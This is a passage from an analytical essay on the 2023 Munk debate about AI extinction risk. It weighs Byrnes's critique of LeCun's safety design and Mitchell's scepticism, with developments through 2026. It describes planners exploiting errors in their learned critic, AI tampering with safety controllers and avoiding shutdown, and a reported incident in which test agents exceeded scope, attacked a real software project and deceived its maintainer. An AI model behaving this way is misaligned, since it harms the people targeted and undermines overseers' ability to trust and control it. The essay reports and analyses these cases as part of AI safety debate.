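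Byrnes offers this outcome as one of a nearly endless number of strange cases that the score would get wrong, not as a prediction. A reader replied that the fault was in the choice of questions, and that the AI should instead predict how people today would judge an outcome if they knew all about it and nobody had manipulated them. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's proposal was easy to improve. But he wants a strong reason to believe that the AI won't want to kill people, and he says nobody, including him, has a proposal that provides one.

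### Why the AI's own planning makes the errors worse

Even with better questions, two learned parts of the system would have to judge things unlike anything in their training data.

The network that predicts the score was trained only on the frames that people rated. Byrnes imagines that it wrongly gives a high score to films of happy people. The AI then starts making its own films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score even further. The critic was trained on situations the AI has already been in. An AI that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in its past, and the critic may badly misjudge them.

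Most AI systems make mistakes on unfamiliar input. The difference here is that the actor keeps whatever plan has the lowest predicted cost, so it is in effect searching for the critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic wildly overrates one plan in a million. An AI that chose a plan at random would almost never pick one of these. An AI that compared ten million plans would come across at least one with a probability of

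1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

and would probably choose it. A more capable planner considers more plans, which makes the problem worse. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper on how AI systems exploit loopholes in their objectives, describes decades of such surprises and treats resistance to them as a central problem for safe AI.

Designers could penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks this idea may have some merit, but the obvious versions would also severely limit the AI's ability to make discoveries, which is much of the reason to build it.

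A reader pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost gets its input from the AI's internal representation of the world, not from raw video. Byrnes granted that this might make the scoring network more reliable, but thought it would make rating harder, since people would have to rate internal states they can't interpret. He was also puzzled about how a module that must never change could read a representation that keeps changing as the AI learns.

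### Replies to Byrnes

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Roman Leventov tried to repair the design. He would add an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much of a plan's appeal comes from the social drives and how much from things like power and resources. A robot can reasonably think about saving energy while it opens a cupboard, but if that concern dominates its plan for a whole day among people, the controller makes it plan again. He would also add critics that check plans against ethics, psychology and other disciplines.

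Leventov admits that the controller could fail and that the robot could tamper with it. He also says that people themselves disagree on ethics, and that the project would need an enormous amount of new science. Byrnes replies that he wouldn't know what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. The controller wouldn't catch Byrnes's example, because the appeal of the drugged patients comes entirely from the social drives.

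A reader of *Munk AI debate* thought the problem would mostly be solved in the course of making AI capable. The reader wrote that when AI learns by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning), leaving its subgoals unconstrained usually produces failure or something useless. Capable AI would therefore have constrained subgoals, and making it safe would be more like nuclear safety, where nothing is trying to outwit the engineers.

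Recent coding agents give this some support. Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, told Byrnes in early 2026 that he used to think an AI given any task would try to optimise the whole universe for it. Anthropic's Claude Code instead does the job and waits for the next instruction. But the reader's argument works less well for LeCun's design. LeCun's AI could use its world model to work out the benefits of avoiding shutdown in advance, whereas an AI that learns only by trial and error has to discover them by chance.

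The best defence of LeCun is probably the one in *Munk Debate on AI*, which presents him as wanting safety work to be empirical. On this view, AI will progress gradually from mouse level to human level, and engineers will fix problems as they find them. Byrnes mainly worries about the order of the work. If researchers leave the intrinsic cost until last, they could have a recipe, perhaps even an open-source one, for powerful AI that doesn't care about people, without having one for powerful AI that does. He compares this to engineering a new intelligent species and treating its attitude to humans as a detail.

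Both sides have a point. A mouse-level robot that made strange films to raise its own score would be harmless, and engineers could learn a lot from it. But it couldn't drug a hospital full of people, so testing wouldn't show whether it would if it could. A weak AI that depends on people also has good reason to behave well, whatever its drives are.

Safety also depends on how much time there is for testing. Byrnes told Liron that he expects the next kind of AI to go from near obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two, or even faster, which would leave few chances to learn from mistakes. LeCun expects many more chances. Neither can offer much evidence about how fast an AI that doesn't exist yet will improve.

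### Good AI against bad AI

If Byrnes is right, LeCun's answer to malicious users also fails. Good people can't use more powerful good AI to stop bad AI if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI good. Having more people and money would only let them build more AI that doesn't do what they want.

If LeCun is right, the good side will have AI it can trust, but part of the worry about misuse remains. Facebook's 95.6% is impressive for hate speech, where the posts that get through do limited harm. If a defence stopped the same share of a hundred attempts to start a deadly pandemic, about four would succeed. More powerful AI would help the defenders only if defence was feasible and they had the AI in time.

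LeCun's design also puts the AI's drives in a single module. He wants that module to be immutable, but an owner with access to the code could replace it. Publishing a safe AI would then give a malicious user everything needed to build a dangerous one except the new drives. Byrnes told Liron that the story of good AI protecting people from bad AI was "dubious and scary" even setting aside his own objection that sufficiently powerful good AI won't exist.

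### What has changed since 2023

LeCun has left Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that develops world models. He said that Mark Zuckerberg had backed his project, but that Meta's AI organisation shifted its focus to catching up on LLMs in 2025, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. AMI Labs has raised about $1 billion and promises AI that is "controllable and safe", as *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI That Understands the Physical World* reports.

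LeCun's view of safety has barely changed. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are made safe "by design" rather than by fine-tuning, as LLMs are. He wants to give AI an objective and guardrails that limit its plans as it makes them. At a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said a world model predicts what the world will be like after an imagined action.

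Such predictions are useful for safety because an AI can't avoid harm it doesn't foresee, but it also has to recognise the harm as bad. A guardrail that limits how hard a robot arm can push is easy to write and test, while one that forbids manipulating people needs a way to recognise manipulation, including kinds nobody has seen before. This is the problem Byrnes raised about the score. LeCun says his company's models can already spot physically impossible events in video, which is progress on the world model, but he doesn't appear to have published an intrinsic cost for a general-purpose AI.

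LeCun's prediction about LLMs is going badly. In June 2023, he told Griffiths that LLMs of the current kind would disappear within five years, replaced by AI that was easier to control and could perhaps reason and plan. More than three years later, LLMs are the basis of the coding agents that impressed Liron, and even Meta chose them over LeCun's project. Developers have taught them to reason through problems step by step, but they still produce text one piece at a time. LeCun hasn't changed his mind, and calls the idea that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete nonsense".

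The bet matters because LeCun also said that LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe". His reassurance was about their replacement, so it doesn't cover the AI that people use now. Calling LLMs unsafe is also hard to reconcile with his claim that people will drop unsafe designs, since companies have spent the years since then making LLMs more powerful. He could answer that LLMs are too limited to be an existential threat, but then they haven't yet seriously tested his claim.

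Byrnes has become more pessimistic. In 2023 he put the risk of extinction within 30 years above 50%, and in the 2026 interview he put the chance of doom at 90%, with caveats about what such a number means. In April 2025 he published another critique with almost the same title as his critique of LeCun. It addressed "The Era of Experience", an essay in which the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI will increasingly learn from its own experience. He thinks LeCun's design is not the only one with an unsolved alignment problem.

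Byrnes told Liron that the friendliness of LLMs is no evidence about the AI he fears. He thinks LLMs mostly act like people because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text. He expects an AI that chooses actions for their results to be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to make it kind. LLMs do get some training in choosing actions this way, but Byrnes thinks it adds little. He cited a study in which models with this training usually found no answers that the original model couldn't find in a thousand tries. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits (2^10 = 1,024), while he thinks imitation provides hundreds or thousands.

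Byrnes admitted he doesn't know the labs' secrets, and his estimate could become outdated as they do more training based on results. If such training produced much more capable LLMs that stayed kind, that would undermine his argument. He expects the opposite, saying of attempts to extend LLMs in this way that "you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both."

LLMs have so far done little to settle Byrnes's dispute with LeCun. Friendly LLMs don't reassure Byrnes, because he expects a different kind of AI, and LeCun already considered LLMs unsafe, so he needn't be troubled by badly behaved ones, such as the agents that broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. To be persuaded, Byrnes would need to see an actual intrinsic cost, a training environment, and a good reason to think the approach would hold up against a powerful planner. He guesses that the human version of the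 intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but says nobody knows what they are. LeCun would have reason to reconsider if an AI of his own design kept getting around its guardrails in the test environment, however often engineers repaired them.

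## The disagreement with Mitchell over time, common sense and evidence

LeCun thinks he can make human-level AI safe. Mitchell doubts that anybody is close to building AI that would need it, so a flaw in LeCun's design gives her no new reason to worry. Byrnes would try to persuade her of these propositions instead:

- Nobody should be 99% sure that AI is more than 30 years away from a given ability.
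- Thirty years is still part of the foreseeable future.
- An AI can know what people consider right without being motivated by it.
- Something can be an existential risk even if no tested mathematical model proves it.

### Mitchell's case

Mitchell told Griffiths before the debate that AI systems don't want anything, and she still thinks so. In June 2026 she wrote in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that an LLM has "no self-generated desires or motivations", whereas most people care deeply about the consequences of their actions.

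Mitchell also thinks that intelligence includes understanding what people mean. In her opening statement in Toronto, according to Video Highlight, she called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but has no common sense. If someone asked such a machine to fix climate change and it did so by wiping out humanity, it would have missed that people want a stable climate so that they can go on living. Mitchell considers that a failure of intelligence, and said it would make no sense to give such a machine unchecked autonomy and resources.

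Mitchell also bases her doubt on the history of AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell thinks today's forecasters rely too much on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and wrongly treat a job as a list of separate tasks.

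Mitchell bases her argument about society's layers of protection on the study of complex systems. When Griffiths asked whether AI might be the last straw for an already fragile world, she replied that complex systems are fragile "but they're also resilient". On stage, she also said that information about making weapons is already online, and that an attack big enough to destroy humanity would need a series of highly improbable events.

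### How sure anyone can be about the next 30 years

Being 99% sure that something won't happen for 30 years is a stronger claim than it sounds. If it has the same chance p of happening each year, then

(1 − p)^30 = 0.99

and p is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,000. At that rate, the total chance would take about 2,000 years to reach 50%. The yearly chance could of course be close to zero now and rise later, but then a person has to be almost certain that it won't rise much within 30 years.

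Byrnes doubts that anyone knows this much about AI research. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was "an obscure backwater" and people bragged about home computers with 8 MB of memory. He agrees with Mitchell that LLMs are a dead end, but he notes that many researchers work on other things. Human-level AI may need a better grasp of cause and effect, which Judea Pearl is working on, or a built-in sense of everyday physics, which Josh Tenenbaum is working on. Byrnes objects equally to 99% confidence that a given ability will arrive within 30 years.

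Byrnes inferred Mitchell's 99% confidence from the way she ruled out dangerous AI in the foreseeable future; she never gave that figure herself. *Melanie Miller says as someone who has worked in AI for decades* (2018), a blog post that gets her surname wrong in the title, lends his reading some support. It quotes a *New York Times* article in which she said she had seen similar predictions of imminent human-level AI fail and was "certain" that the latest would too. But she was writing about AI that other people called imminent, and she could be sure it wouldn't arrive within five years without being sure it wouldn't arrive within 30.

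The failed predictions don't justify much confidence about the next 30 years either. They show that experts are bad at forecasting AI, and experts have also been too pessimistic about its progress. Tegmark told Griffiths that, three years before the debate, most AI researchers had thought AI would take decades to master language.

One reader of Byrnes's post argued that the two sides have unequal burdens of proof. The reader wrote that a 5% chance of human-level AI within 20 years is enough to make safety urgent, while the optimists' argument that it is far off holds only if that chance is practically zero. The reader added that even a 0.0001% chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths.

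Another reader thought the argument came too close to "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. By similar reasoning, somebody could claim that life on Earth already involves unimaginable suffering, and that AI should wipe out most complex life and start again. Few people could rule out the claim with certainty, but that is a poor reason to act on it.

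The objection is fair when the probability is as small as one in a million. Byrnes cites the same estimate for asteroids, and a risk that size justifies some precautions but not much alarm. At 1%, the expected deaths would be 80 million, and the case for action would be much stronger. But someone would then have to give evidence for the 1%, because the size of a loss doesn't show how likely it is.

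Byrnes's claim that 30 years is foreseeable works better as advice about planning than as a claim about prediction. People routinely discuss what climate change might do in 2053 or 2100, and he says the climate would be even worse without renewable energy investments made more than 30 years ago. People also plan cities and retirements that far ahead, and one US military programme has plans for the 2080s.

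Mitchell could answer that engineers know roughly how a bridge will age, while nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. That is true, but this lack of knowledge also makes it harder to be confident that dangerous AI won't arrive. People often prepare despite uncertainty, as when they save for retirement without knowing how long they will live.

### Progress and forecasts since 2023

Progress since the debate has made very high confidence harder to defend. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. People could solve all of its environments, while leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the test's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head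 Gets Dumb* (2026).

Mitchell argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in real life, and the gap between 70.3% and 100% shows how much a score can depend on the setup. Her essay describes a study in which AI models did much worse on simple word problems after Apple researchers added irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. These are good reasons not to treat a high score as proof of human-level intelligence. But if a score can rise from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, we can't infer much from a low score today about what AI will be unable to do in 30 years.

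The AI Futures Project says in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts could turn out wrong, as Simon's did. But to be 99% sure that such AI is over 30 years away, a person has to dismiss them almost completely. Someone who gave the group's low figure of 35% only a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise put the chance at zero, would still end up with 3.5% before 2028 alone. Forecasters can also expect such AI soon without being certain. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), from a research institute that considers superhuman AI extremely dangerous, says only that its staff would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away.

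None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. ARC-AGI-3 measures only reasoning, and to estimate the probability of extinction, a forecaster needs a view on what superhuman AI will be motivated to do and whether people could stop it, as well as when it will arrive. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen is more worried that people will use AI to oppress and kill each other.

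### Knowing what is right and doing it

Mitchell had already used the common-sense argument against Stuart Russell in an episode of the Munk Debates podcast, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*. The episode's page presents the critics' view that AI is nowhere near matching the human ability to understand and generalise, and may never match it.

*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a blog post about the episode, describes Mitchell's example of a machine that uses up all the energy in the universe to do one simple task. She said it would be a mistake to call this machine superhuman, because it would lack common sense that even humans have. Russell answered that a powerful AI could have good or bad goals, and that it is very hard to write down everything people mean by "good".

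According to the post, Russell and Mitchell were using "intelligent" in different senses. Russell meant the ability to influence the future in pursuit of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly and helpful. Her usage is understandable, since people might hesitate to call a company intelligent just because it pursues a short-sighted goal very well. But even without the word, the question remains whether a machine could be powerful without being friendly.

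Byrnes thinks an AI could have common sense about facts without being motivated by common-sense values. Knowing that mice are smaller than elephants is common sense, and so is knowing that it's bad to murder a friend and take his stuff. A high-functioning sociopath can be good at the factual kind and know what other people consider wrong, yet not be motivated by it. Byrnes expects AI to be like this unless researchers find new ways to prevent it. A reader of the post about the Russell debate made a similar point, that a person may discover what their parents wanted them to want and still stick with their own desires.

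A real AI system has now provided some evidence about this. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave a cybersecurity challenge to AI agents, which are models that can use tools to act over many steps. In 10 of 122 runs, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, agents took actions outside the scope of the test. Most of these came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which targeted a real software project and tried to deceive one of its maintainers. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

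The institute later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model did not attack less often when told the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

This doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use. In the original test, the institute turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they believed was real.

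Mitchell's comment on the original incident was "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that calling this "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind it, and compares it to older AI systems that found unexpected shortcuts to their goals. Her explanation helps show why the model attacked at all. But the replay still supports Byrnes's narrower point, because a model that could describe an attack as harmful carried it out anyway. Mitchell could say that the model only produced plausible words about harm without understanding them, but that wouldn't make much difference to the person it attacked.

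Mitchell has a better argument against instrumental convergence, Bengio's worry that AI will seek power as a step towards its goals. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she points out that a person who is asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources first. She is right that intelligent agents don't have to behave this way, and coding agents that finish a task and wait for the next one are evidence for this. But people also care about many things besides the coffee, including what others think of them, so her example is less reassuring about a machine that doesn't care about such things.

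### Evidence and the alien fleet

Byrnes imagines that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships coming closer to Earth every year. Nobody could use a model tested on past cases to calculate the chance that the aliens would wipe people out, yet it would clearly be wrong to call that chance negligible. The best model he can think of uses the fact that species on Earth have sometimes wiped each other out. If that is good enough for judging the risk from the aliens, he says, it should be good enough for advanced AI, which would have a lot in common with a new intelligent species.

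The example shows that a risk can be real before anyone can measure it, but it assumes that astronomers have already seen the fleet. Mitchell disputes that dangerous AI is coming, so for her the situation is more like hearing that aliens might exist and might one day build ships. Byrnes needs separate evidence that dangerous AI is coming, and the progress since 2023 is better evidence of that than his example.

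It's also unclear that Mitchell demanded a mathematical model. According to Video Highlight, she asked for scientific evidence and empirical data, which could include experiments on how AI systems behave. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she explains why she is so strict about evidence by telling the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A psychologist found that the horse failed when it couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because it was reading people's faces.

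This kind of experiment is a good way to find out what an existing AI can do. But nobody can run a controlled experiment on an AI that doesn't exist yet, and waiting until it exists could mean waiting until the danger has arrived. On stage, Tegmark tried to reverse the burden of proof by asking Mitchell for extraordinary evidence that AI was not a threat. That goes too far, since people can't disprove every imagined danger. It would be fairer for both sides to use the evidence they have, such as tests of current systems, and to be less confident the further they extrapolate from it.

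### Mitchell's views since the debate

Mitchell's view of how far AI could get has changed more than her view of whether it could end humanity. In 2025 she replied to the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of approaching superintelligence. She said his claims lacked scientific evidence and that training data could explain his examples, including chatbots with hidden agendas, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that science fiction has led people to take extreme scenarios too seriously. She complained about famous people who call AI systems devious and scheming, and about politicians who make policy on that basis.

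In her *Yale Review* essay, Mitchell is sympathetic to the view that AI is a "normal" technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They think AI could transform society, but they reject treating it as a separate species.

By the summer of 2026, though, Mitchell sounded less certain about what AI would be able to do. She told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI this far. Asked about AI solving research problems in mathematics, she recalled that the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion without leading to much in other fields. But she called it "a big question" whether success in mathematics meant machines were on their way to taking over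 everything. These remarks are much closer to Byrnes's advice about uncertainty than her *Times* article was.

She has also become more worried about what people let AI do. In April she said that systems with access to somebody's bank account could have "catastrophic effects" even if they were only role-playing. She didn't mean human extinction, and her main concerns were fake information and people trusting AI too much. But the remark weakens her 2023 reassurance that it would make no sense to give unchecked autonomy to a machine without common sense, because she now worries that people are trusting machines with things the machines can't handle.

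### Whether society could absorb the shock

Mitchell could accept all four of Byrnes's propositions and still oppose the motion. She could agree that superhuman AI might arrive within 30 years, that it might not care about people, and that nobody needs a tested model to worry about it. She could then say that society's layers of protection would prevent extinction. Byrnes says a full estimate of the risk has to include the balance between attack and defence, but none of his propositions covers it.

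Mitchell's argument is strongest when the threat is a lone attacker. Suppose an attack has to get past five independent layers of protection, each of which stops 90% of attempts. The chance of getting through is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If AI helped the attacker get past each layer half the time, the chance would be 0.5^5, or about 3%, and at least one of a hundred such attackers would probably succeed. Defenders could also use AI to strengthen the layers. Resilience therefore depends on how much AI helps each side, which can't be determined from her observation that society has coped with earlier shocks.

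The incident at the AI Security Institute shows the value and limits of such layers. General monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and an alert maintainer refused the malicious code. But the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it happened. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in several AI incidents that summer.

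Resilience to sudden shocks also offers little protection against Tegmark's scenario in which people gradually hand over control, because the institutions that are supposed to protect society would be the ones handing it over. When Griffiths put a version of this scenario to Mitchell, she replied, without mentioning resilience, that humans were a big part of what AI is and that she didn't expect AI to become capable and autonomous enough to replace them "in any near future".
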